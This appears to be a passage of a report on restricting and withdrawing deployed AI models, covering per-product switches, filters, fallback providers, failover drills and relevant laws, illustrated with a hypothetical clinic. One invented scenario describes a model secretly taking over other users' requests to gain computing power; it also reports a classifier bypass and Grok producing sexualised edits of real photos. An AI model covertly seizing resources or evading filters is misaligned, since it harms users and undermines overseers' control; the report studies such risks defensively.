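| What Larkfield has prepared | Calls passed to nurses per day | Support questions unanswered per day | Programmers without their tool |
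|---|---|---|---|
| One shared switch | 2,000 | 6,000 | 40 |
| A switch for each product | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| A switch for each product and a chest-pain rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The chest-pain rule causes the least disruption, but it works only if staff know exactly what is wrong with the model. The rule would miss a caller who complains of "tightness", and a model that underrates heart attacks may underrate strokes too. Larkfield would do better to stop the whole triage line first, then switch to the narrower rule once nurses have checked how the model handles other symptoms.

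Even with separate switches, all three products run on the same weights, so a fault found in one could appear in another. A patient might ask the support desk, "My chest hurts, can I still come on Thursday?" The model could confirm the appointment when it should tell the patient to call an ambulance. Larkfield would have to test the support desk for the same fault before leaving it on.

### Seven ways to separate users and functions

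Each method separates different things, and each needs some preparation.

| Method | What the operator can stop alone | What the method cannot separate | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature switch | One function, such as image generation | Other routes to the same function | Software that still works without the function, and a list of every route to it |
| Snapshot fixed for each product | Products on one faulty version | Products on other versions with the same fault | Products tested on different versions, all still in service |
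| Separate serving clusters (cells) | Service to one group of customers | Faults in the weights, which every cell shares | A full set of servers, routers and filters for each cell |
| Customer tiers | Access for one class of customer | Individual people behind a business account | Verified identities |
| Essential-user list | Access for everyone not on the list | Listed users from the fault | Agreed names, contacts and secure accounts |
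| Tool permissions | One kind of action, such as cancelling appointments | Bad advice from good advice | Software outside the model that checks each action |
| Filter that diverts requests | Requests on one subject | Dangerous requests from similar harmless ones | A tested classifier and a weaker model with room for the extra traffic |

A cell is a complete copy of the serving system that handles a fixed group of customers. If a bad setting brings down one of ten equal cells, about a tenth of customers lose service. Cells could have contained a fault like the routing error that degraded Claude in August 2025, as long as Anthropic had not made the same faulty change in all of them. They would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattering responses, because every cell would have run the same model.

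Cloud services already offer some of the separation needed to cut off one part of a service alone. Ansari reports that Amazon sets usage limits separately for each region, and that Anthropic lets customers restrict processing to the United States. However, separate locations do not guarantee separate capacity. Anthropic's US and global options share a single usage limit, so a runaway program on one could use up a customer's allowance on both.

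Removing a tool is often the mildest way to restrict an agent. Larkfield's support desk could lose the ability to cancel appointments and still answer questions about them. The software that carries out cancellations has to enforce the restriction, since a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. All four providers in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) let customers define which tools a model can call. According to Ansari, only OpenAI offers a ready-made isolated environment for running them, so other providers' customers mostly have to build their own.

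### Who keeps access?

Customer tiers are useful in an emergency only if they reflect who the customers are. OpenAI's paid tiers, as Ansari describes them, depend on how much a customer has spent, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000. Such tiers can limit what a new account does, but they don't exclude a criminal who is willing to spend $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' apps. To identify those users, the developer would need its customers to check identities and share the results, which is partly why Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in June 2026.

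An essential-user list identifies who keeps access when everyone else loses it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers sort customers in advance into individuals, businesses and safety-critical users (such as companies that run mental health apps), so that staff know whom to contact first.

One of their invented scenarios shows a weakness of such lists. A model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power, and about 15% of its answers stop making sense. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users, who still get nonsense about 15% of the time. Staff don't work out until 5 a.m. that something has tampered with the requests, and they then shut the model down for the essential users too.

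Exempting essential users makes sense when the danger is that other people might misuse the model. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to use it to write malware. But if the model's own answers are dangerous, the exemption keeps the faulty model running where it can do the most harm. Larkfield's triage line would have a strong case for exemption during a hacking scare, but it should be the first product to stop if the model gives bad medical advice. Larkfield's use of the model for billing questions needs no exemption in either case. The exemption list should therefore name products and types of emergency, not just companies.

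In June 2026, two weeks after the shutdown, the government restored Mythos 5 for some organisations through an exemption for trusted partners, which worked much like an essential-user list. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on the names beforehand, those organisations might have kept the model throughout, though officials who distrusted Anthropic might still have refused.

### Filters that divert requests to a weaker model

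Fable 5's classifiers restrict individual capabilities while the rest of the model stays in use. When they flag a biology request, Anthropic now sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in that field. The company accepts this disadvantage to legitimate users because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic.

That burden is heavy for some professions. Anthropic diverts a large share of questions on virology, toxicology and drug design, and advises against using its Fable models for professional biology research. It also tells customers to expect frequent diversions during routine cybersecurity work. Users can trigger a diversion without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic says the checks in Opus 5 conversations also cover files, stored memory and search results. A patient's toxicology report could set off a similar filter at Larkfield.

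Even an accurate filter will mostly divert harmless requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100 million requests, it would catch 990 malicious ones and divert about a million harmless ones. Sending these to a weaker model does less damage than refusing them, because most users still get a usable answer.

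A filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model's weights, so anyone who gets past the filter can use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback has a similar limit, because it steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability to give them. Customers who can fine-tune a model may also undo safeguards that were trained into it, though a filter on the developer's own servers can still work after fine-tuning.

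Ansari rated twenty technical controls, including filters, usage limits and tool permissions, against different kinds of adversary. Thirteen were adequate against users with few resources, but only three were adequate against users with state-level resources. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but the Fable 5 bypass is consistent with them, since skilled testers found it within three days.

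### Gemini's pictures of people, 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the feature did this even where it made no sense, producing inaccurate historical pictures. It also refused some harmless requests. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) reports that Google admitted the problem on 21 February and announced a pause the next day.

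The pause covered only images of people in the Gemini app. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the app was separate from Search, the company's other products and its underlying models. A model called Imagen 2 generated the images, and the problem came from how Google had tuned the feature for Gemini. Because the fault was in one product, Google could remove it by restricting that product. The feature was also only three weeks old, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

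Repairing the feature took about six months. In August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users in English. Google still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. A capability that takes a day to remove can therefore take months to restore, and may return only in part.

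### Grok's picture editing, 2026

Restricting Grok was harder, because many of its users wanted the harmful pictures. The Independent reported that X began offering a tool for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, posted a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the tool rose sharply. According to a news report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Grok made more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced over 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, almost 25,000 of which included children.

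xAI limited the tool on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, 11 days after launch. It said this would stop anonymous abuse, but it left the capability with anyone willing to pay. The block on undressing real people, which covered subscribers too, followed on 14 January. X announced the same day, as Kapoor reports, that users could no longer generate pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X in countries where such pictures were illegal. X's statement did not describe these limits as temporary.

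The restrictions reduced the harm on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of 20,000 images sampled from the last week of December and New Year's Day showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. It had fallen by the time the final block was announced, so earlier steps such as the subscriber limit probably caused part of the drop. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that users could easily get round the new block.

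People could also get the same pictures outside X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. Reuters reporters sent the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to make the pictures sexual or humiliating. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly identical requests, so xAI could have blocked far more of them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem persisted.

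xAI can hardly have overlooked its own app. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle also cites internal documents which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, so a shortage of staff may explain some of the gaps. Grok came in three variants, yet X did not assess it in any of the three annual risk reports that it had published under EU law. A company that lists all the routes to a capability in such a report at least has to decide what to do about each one. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not decided the case by early December.

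Governments could intervene quickly only by blocking Grok entirely, as Indonesia and Malaysia did on 10 and 11 January. This also stopped people from using it for harmless questions. Only xAI could turn off picture editing and leave the rest of Grok running.

Cutting off a single product, customer group or capability is much less effective against a harm that users seek, because they can look for it elsewhere. The developer then has to close every route to it at about the same time. Google did not have this problem with Gemini's inaccurate pictures, because hardly anyone wanted them.

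### Copies that other companies run

A developer may not control every route to its model, so customers may meet different restrictions depending on where they buy access. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier for Fable on 6 August 2026, the change reached its own apps and API first, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until such an update reaches every service, someone who wants the blocked capability can try one that still has the old filter. Cloud companies may also add their own filters. According to Ansari, Google runs a separate check for child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud.

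O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of which partners hold a model's weights and require those partners by contract to carry out any restriction. They also suggest that companies that rent out computing power could shut down a dangerous model on their own servers. Such a company can stop a whole deployment, but it may be unable to switch off one feature inside it.

### The price of keeping things separate

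Cells need more servers than a shared pool, because idle servers in one cell cannot handle another cell's demand. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With a safety margin of three standard deviations, a shared pool needs 1,150 servers. If the developer splits its customers among ten equal cells whose demand varies independently, each cell averages 100 servers with a standard deviation of about 16, and needs about 147 with the same margin. Together the cells need about 1,474 servers, or 28% more than the pool. The real difference would be smaller, since most customers are busy at the same hours, and it would disappear if demand in all the cells rose and fell exactly together.

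The developer needs extra capacity for other cells to take over from one that fails. With ten cells, each of the remaining nine has to handle about 11% more traffic, while with two, the remaining cell has to handle twice its usual traffic. Smaller cells reduce the extra capacity needed, but a large model may need many chips to hold one copy of its weights, which limits how small a cell can be.

Switches are easier to add than to test. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations. Testing each switch alone takes ten tests, and testing every pair takes another 45. A product that nobody has tried with a feature turned off may crash in an emergency because it depends on a response from the missing part. Separate snapshots also add work, because the developer has to keep servers running for each version and check every safety fix on all of them.

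Isolation also slows updates. If a developer updates ten cells one after another and watches each for six hours, the last cell gets the update more than two days after the first. Its customers would wait that long for a security fix. Updating all the cells at once avoids the delay, but then a bad update can break them all, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed machines around the world.

Larkfield could set up separate keys, an off switch for each product and a chest-pain rule with perhaps a few days of programming. Running the triage line on a different model version would take more work, because staff would have to test and maintain prompts for two versions. Both versions might still underrate chest pain.

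## What makes a fallback work when the main model is gone?

Separate switches let Larkfield stop only its triage line, but about 2,000 people a day will still ring with symptoms. Larkfield could fall back on the previous version of the model, another provider's model, ordinary software such as a fixed questionnaire, or its nurses.

| Fallback | Quality lost | Time to switch | Main cost | Failures it does not cover |
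|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Little at first, more once staff have tuned prompts to the new one | Minutes if it is still running, about a day for GPT-4o | Servers for two versions | Faults in both versions, broken servers, an order against the provider |
| Another provider's model | Unknown until tested | Minutes with preparation, weeks without | A second set of prompts and tests | Errors that both models make, shared data centres, a rush of other customers |
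| Ordinary software | Large, since it handles only cases that someone foresaw | Seconds to minutes | Writing the rules and keeping them up to date | Unusual symptoms, a broken phone system |
| Human staff | Little per call if they are in practice, but long waits | Minutes for staff on duty, months to rehire | Wages and regular practice | More calls than staff can take |

The previous version works best as a fallback when a new update caused the problem, but the cause is often something else. If the servers are broken, an older model running on them would fail too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause in language-model services.

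A questionnaire can serve as a fallback because it doesn't need a model. It can screen every caller for chest pain, breathing problems and bleeding, and transfer callers to a nurse if they answer yes to any question. But it will miss a caller whose only reported symptom is a heavy feeling in one arm.

Nurses would catch that, but there may be too few of them. If each call takes eight minutes and each nurse spends seven hours a day on the phone, 2,000 calls are a day's work for 38 nurses. Twelve nurses could take 630. If the questionnaire passes on one caller in four, the nurses get 500 calls and can manage, so the two fallbacks work much better together than either does alone.

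### How long the previous version stays available

Providers' policies on retiring old versions, such as OpenAI's six months' notice, mostly help customers plan a migration. They don't guarantee a fallback in an emergency, because the provider can set aside the notice period for safety reasons and the old version may have the same fault as the new one.

A fallback has to be already running if customers can't wait while a developer brings a stored model back into service. The developer has to find servers for the model, load it and check that current safety filters work with it. Storing weights is cheap, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, but a stored model still has to go through these steps before customers can use it.

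Larkfield can download an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, and no provider could then switch off its copy. But Larkfield would have to run the model, test it and fix its faults, which is a lot of work for a chain of clinics.

### GitLab's failover procedure

*AI Gateway: LLM Provider Failover Procedure* gives the steps that engineers at GitLab, a software development platform, follow when a model provider fails. GitLab lists the model that each AI feature uses in a configuration file, which it packages with the program it installs on its servers. To change the file, engineers normally have to submit a code change and deploy a new package, which takes 30 to 60 minutes.

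GitLab therefore added a setting that overrides the file while leaving the package as it is. Engineers change the setting and redeploy the existing package, which takes about two to five minutes. The steps are:

1. An engineer opens Vault, where GitLab keeps secret settings, and enters the features to move and the models they should use. Any feature left out keeps its usual model. The engineer also logs the change in a production change request.
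2. The engineer turns on fast deployments, finds the deployment that is currently serving customers and reruns its final job. The program restarts and reads the new setting.
3. Once the provider recovers, the engineer turns fast deployments off and deletes the new entries, taking care to leave any older ones. This change can wait for the next routine deployment.

If an engineer reruns an older deployment by mistake in the second step, GitLab's servers go back to an older program, which could undo security fixes. Under the procedure, engineers should compare the deployment's code version with the latest one before rerunning it. They also need access to Vault, and anyone without it has to file an IT request during the outage.

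The two to five minutes covers only the switch and excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. GitLab's worked example moves two features from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Google's cloud to the same model on Amazon's, which would help if Google's cloud failed. If Anthropic withdrew the model, it would be unavailable on both clouds, as Fable 5 was in June 2026. GitLab could use the same setting to switch to another company's model, but only if its engineers had already connected that model and tested the prompts on it.

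### When the main service and the fallback fail together

A service that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. If instead a tenth of each service's outages come from a cause that also stops the other, both are down about 0.05% of the time, or more than four hours a year. Even if only one outage in a hundred is shared, both are down for about 39 minutes a year.

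Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause might be an outage at a data centre that both providers rent, a government order that covers several companies, or a fault in Larkfield's own software for switching between providers, which would leave it unable to reach either model.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found 93 minutes in which all three had problems. If three services failed independently and each was down 0.5% of the time, they would all be down at once for about four seconds a year.

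That comparison is exaggerated because the 93 minutes include partial faults, which are more common than full outages. OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes and affected only some users, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), though a second period of errors followed.

The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic said only that it had an infrastructure problem, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says it was unclear which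 partners were affected. ChatGPT's outage started more than an hour later, so its timing could be a coincidence.

A company that had chosen Grok as its fallback for Claude had no working model for most of that morning, whatever the cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge this risk when providers don't explain overlapping failures.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

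The choice of fallback depends on why the main model is gone. Any working model can replace one that is offline because a data centre lost power. But if the developer withdraws a model because it underestimates how serious chest pain is, the substitute has to assess chest pain correctly.

When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), this happened 60% of the time across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies.

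Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. If each model is wrong on 8% of questions, two independent models would both be wrong on 0.64% of them, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. So when one of these models is wrong, another has roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too.

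Small open-weight models shared few errors with these three, but they were right only about 66% of the time. Larkfield would gain little from using one as a substitute, because it would make four times as many mistakes.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same maths problems and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models would predict only 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to 17 problems, and the true figure may be lower, because a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by all 67 models.

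*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a test of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, although models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A good substitute therefore usually exists for any one question, but it is hard to know which model it is. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%.

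Larkfield can narrow the choice by running each candidate on recorded calls where a nurse overruled the triage model. It would learn much less from a candidate's average score on ordinary calls.

People's mistakes seem to overlap less than models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models are old and forecasting differs from triage, but the gap is large enough to favour nurses over a second model as the fallback when the first model's judgement is at fault.

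### Is there room for everyone who switches?

Suppose one provider serves 40% of all demand and stops. The others serve the remaining 60%, and each could take on 15% more. Their spare capacity is 15% of 60%, or 9% of total demand, so they can absorb 22.5% of the lost provider's load. To absorb all of it, they would need spare capacity equal to about 67% of their current load.

If everyone switches anyway, the remaining providers receive about 45% more requests than they can handle. Their existing customers, who never used the withdrawn model, then lose service too.

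Something like this happened on a small scale in June 2024, when a surge in requests pushed the AI search service Perplexity over capacity while ChatGPT was down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). In early March 2026, Claude failed under what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that an influx of people boycotting ChatGPT may have contributed. Some users blamed the ChatGPT outage of 3 September on people leaving Claude and Grok, but the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence for that, and OpenAI attributed the outage to the routing error.

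A service can become overloaded even when its provider has enough total capacity. On 14 July 2026 a configuration change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of OpenAI's capacity. Requests failed for about 40 minutes, until the company reversed the change.

Customers' software can make an overload worse by retrying failed requests too often. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 100 conversations that lost their main provider at the same time and moved to a fallback service that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each program whose request failed retried exactly two seconds later, so the retries arrived together. A hundred programs retrying every two seconds send up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The fallback never recovered, and eventually the switching software crashed too.

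The remedy is for programs to double the wait after each failure, up to a limit, and add a random fraction of a second so that they don't all retry at once. That stops the surge in retries but adds no capacity, so at 15 requests a minute, the last of the 100 conversations would still wait more than six minutes.

It would make sense for Larkfield to pay its second provider to reserve capacity for the triage line, and to let billing questions wait.

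### Handing over an agent's unfinished work

A chatbot can change models between two messages with little trouble, but the new model has to process the conversation from the beginning because it can't use the old model's working memory. That memory can run to several gigabytes, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) explains that moving it causes a noticeable delay even between servers that run the same model.

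Stopping an agent in the middle of a task is riskier. Suppose Larkfield's support desk has cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one. If the model stops there, the patient has no appointment and doesn't know it. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules seldom specify what a safe state is.

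For the support desk, a clean stop could mean that every appointment is either moved or unchanged. Larkfield's software would first stop giving the agent new tasks, then let it finish or undo the change in progress, and then cut off its access. If the agent is dangerous, ordinary software should undo the change instead. Because the model could disappear without warning, leaving no time for this shutdown, the software has to record each step as the agent takes it.

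Saved records of an agent's progress are often incomplete. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems that make these records. One type saves the conversation, the agent's memory and the list of remaining steps, but not the files the agent was working on or the state of running programs. An agent restored from such a record could continue from notes that no longer match the files.

Sometimes a system should resume from an older saved state instead of the newest one. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document, then saves an edit that fails a required check, and then breaks down. The agent should resume from the approved document. In the paper's tests, a system could restore the rejected version and still repair it into a valid document, so the finished document did not show that the system had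 resumed from the wrong version.

They also warn against automatically repeating an action that may already have gone through. Larkfield could give every booking request a unique number and have the appointment system ignore any number it has already processed. A substitute could then safely repeat the last request. If that is impossible, the agent should wait for a person to check.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much quality is lost when a weaker model takes over a half-finished programming task. It used 500 real software problems and two pairs of models: Claude Opus 4.7 handing over to Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol handing over to GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the share of problems solved.

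| Who does the work, and what the weaker model receives | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model does the whole task | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| Handover with the full history | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Handover with a summary by the stronger model | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Handover with a summary by the weaker model | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| Handover with the edited files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model does the whole task | 54.6% | 63.6% |

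Passing on the history improves results by about five percentage points compared with passing on the files alone. A summary does nearly as well, but a model that has already been withdrawn cannot write one, so an agent would have to keep its summary up to date while it works. Both models in each pair come from the same company, and a handover between models from different companies might lose more.

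The advice reverses when the main model returns. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67.5% of the problems when it inherited Luna's full history, 79.7% when it received only the edited files, and 83.7% when it started from scratch. The weaker model's mistakes seem to mislead the stronger one. Larkfield should therefore let the returning model restart unfinished tasks unless the substitute has already taken actions that a restart would repeat.

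### Substitutes that fail without an error

The day after Fable 5 disappeared, the developer Mykola Kondratiuk ran an important workflow on another company's model for the first time. Kondratiuk reports in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* that the old prompt produced vague, unusable text and took 20 minutes to rewrite. A worse problem was a silent failure in a step that relied on the model calling a tool to fetch current data. The new model formatted the request slightly differently, so the tool did nothing, and the output looked plausible but contained old data. Opus 4.8 caused similar silent faults when it replaced Fable 5 in Gene Kim's system.

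Standard monitoring checks whether a service replies, how quickly, and with what error code. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes faults that pass all these checks. In one, the service reported success even though the software between customer and model had merged two tool requests into one garbled request. In another, it reported success even though two processes had updated the same conversation at once and one had overwritten the other's message.

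A substitute can also lose track of the conversation. In *ContinuityBench*, a user mentioned a fact early on, such as a favourite cuisine, and asked about it just as the main provider failed. The substitute answered correctly in 744 of 750 cases when the switching software passed on the whole conversation, but never when it passed on only the last message.

The zero is to be expected, because the substitute was never sent the fact. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells switching software, present this omission as standard industry behaviour. But they also say that LiteLLM, a widely used rival, resends the identical request, which would normally include the whole conversation.

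A bug in an early version of the test is more worrying for a clinic. When 100 conversations ran at once, pieces of one ended up in another, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. At Larkfield, the same bug could mix one patient's symptoms into another patient's call.

Larkfield can check for silent faults by sending the triage line test calls with known answers. If the substitute gives a recorded caller with crushing chest pain a routine appointment, the software should stop using it and pass all calls to the questionnaire. These tests could run every few minutes, and more often just after a switch.

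### Fallback drills

An untested fallback may be a bigger weakness than shared outages. Suppose the main service is down for 44 hours a year and the fallback fails to start one time in five, because of an expired password or an outdated prompt. Larkfield would have neither service for about nine hours a year, twice as long as in the earlier example where a tenth of outages were shared. If drills cut the failure rate to one in twenty, the total would fall to about two hours.

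Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and watching whether employees can finish the same task without requesting access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for an engineer. At GitLab, this drill would quickly reveal if an engineer on night duty could not open Vault.

Kondratiuk recommends a one-page list of workflows that shows which model each one uses, whether the workflow must keep running if the model is withdrawn, and when someone last tested its fallback. Only the workflows that must keep running get a tested substitute. At Larkfield, these would include the triage line but not the coding tool.

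Larkfield could first test the substitute on recorded calls, where mistakes harm nobody, and have nurses compare its advice with the main model's. It could then switch live calls to the substitute for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with nurses listening in, and later on a Monday morning, when the lines are busiest. Each drill should include switching back to the main model, since that step can also lose work or leave a feature on the wrong model.

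O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers contact safety-critical customers during an emergency to discuss moving to other systems. A customer that has practised the move needs only to be told when to make it. However, no drill can show how much spare capacity a second provider will have when thousands of other companies switch to it on the same day. Larkfield should therefore also practise for a morning when it has no model, only the questionnaire and twelve nurses.

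## What do laws and company policies already require?

Larkfield would practise for that morning to protect its patients, but a law might also require it to. People often confuse three duties. A developer may have to be able to stop its model. It may have to stop the model when an authority orders it to or when a set condition is met. The developer or its customers may also have to keep services running afterwards.

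A law can let the government call for a shutdown without requiring developers to build the means for one, or the reverse. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and developers must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez points out that the same law only lets the science minister recommend that developers build the means to shut down their systems. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in a stop function but gives no public authority the power to use it.

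The table sorts the main laws and bills by duty. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, applies to banks and other financial firms.

| Law or bill | Being able to stop | Having to stop | Keeping services running | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 14 | Articles 20 and 26 | Backup plans optional (Article 15) | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems inside products |
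| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Article 93 | No | 2 August 2026 |
| DORA | No | Supervisors can make financial firms stop using a service (Article 42) | Articles 11, 28 and 30 | 17 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits a year later |
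| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes | On a government order after an incident | The government must consider requiring it | Not yet law |
| California SB 1047 | Yes | On conditions the developer sets in advance | Developer must consider critical infrastructure | Never (vetoed in 2024) |

### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Three of these (the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law) provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

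California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that mark AI-generated content. A newer Korean law lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. Neither provision would help much if a model suddenly turned out to be dangerous.

However, the survey leaves out laws that were not written for AI, such as the Texas transport code, which requires the state to suspend permits for unsafe self-driving vehicles. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 was based on export controls. Governments therefore have more power to stop AI systems than the survey's count suggests, but they may have to use laws written for other purposes.

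Perez judges that Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. Under China's measures on humanlike chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Providers must also notify users before a service ends, which gives users time to prepare but does not keep the service running.

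Perez finds the same gaps in almost all of these instruments. The regulated company usually judges for itself whether the danger is great enough to require stopping the system. None specifies who may allow a system back into service or on what evidence, so Anthropic and the US government had to negotiate the return of Fable 5.

None of them coordinates a stop across several companies either, although an agent often depends on more than one. If the developer stops the model behind Larkfield's support desk, Larkfield's own software may still carry out cancellations the model already requested. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. No law in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

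A second survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), assessed 24 countries from public information and also found few well prepared. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for limiting risks and controlling deployment. Those arrangements cover much more than withdrawal, so probably even fewer countries have a working procedure for withdrawing a model.

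### The EU AI Act separates systems from models

The AI Act treats a model and a product built on it differently. If Larkfield operated in the EU, its triage line would probably count as a high-risk system, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. Larkfield would probably count as the system's provider, since it built the triage line and put it into service under its own name. Most duties to stop the system would then fall on Larkfield rather than on the company that made the model.

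Article 14 would require Larkfield to let the staff who oversee the triage line interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The separate off switch described earlier would probably satisfy this. Article 20 would require Larkfield to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if it had reason to think the system broke the Act's rules.

Article 26 covers companies that use a high-risk system, whether or not they built it. If a company has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez notes that the provider writes those instructions and that the user has no independent way to find the risks.

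Under Article 79, a national authority can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the rules. The authority sets the deadline, which can be up to 15 working days. Larkfield's triage line would take at least 30,000 calls in that time. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself restrict or withdraw the system. Article 82 covers systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous.

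Most of these requirements are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes an amendment that delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement. According to the National Law Review, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association.

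The delay for high-risk systems does not affect the Commission's power over the general-purpose models those systems are built on. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The request is binding, and a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If a model is available only through its developer's servers, withdrawing it from the market would in practice stop customers from using it. But Article 93 doesn't require the developer to prepare for that, and nobody has to arrange a substitute for companies like Larkfield.

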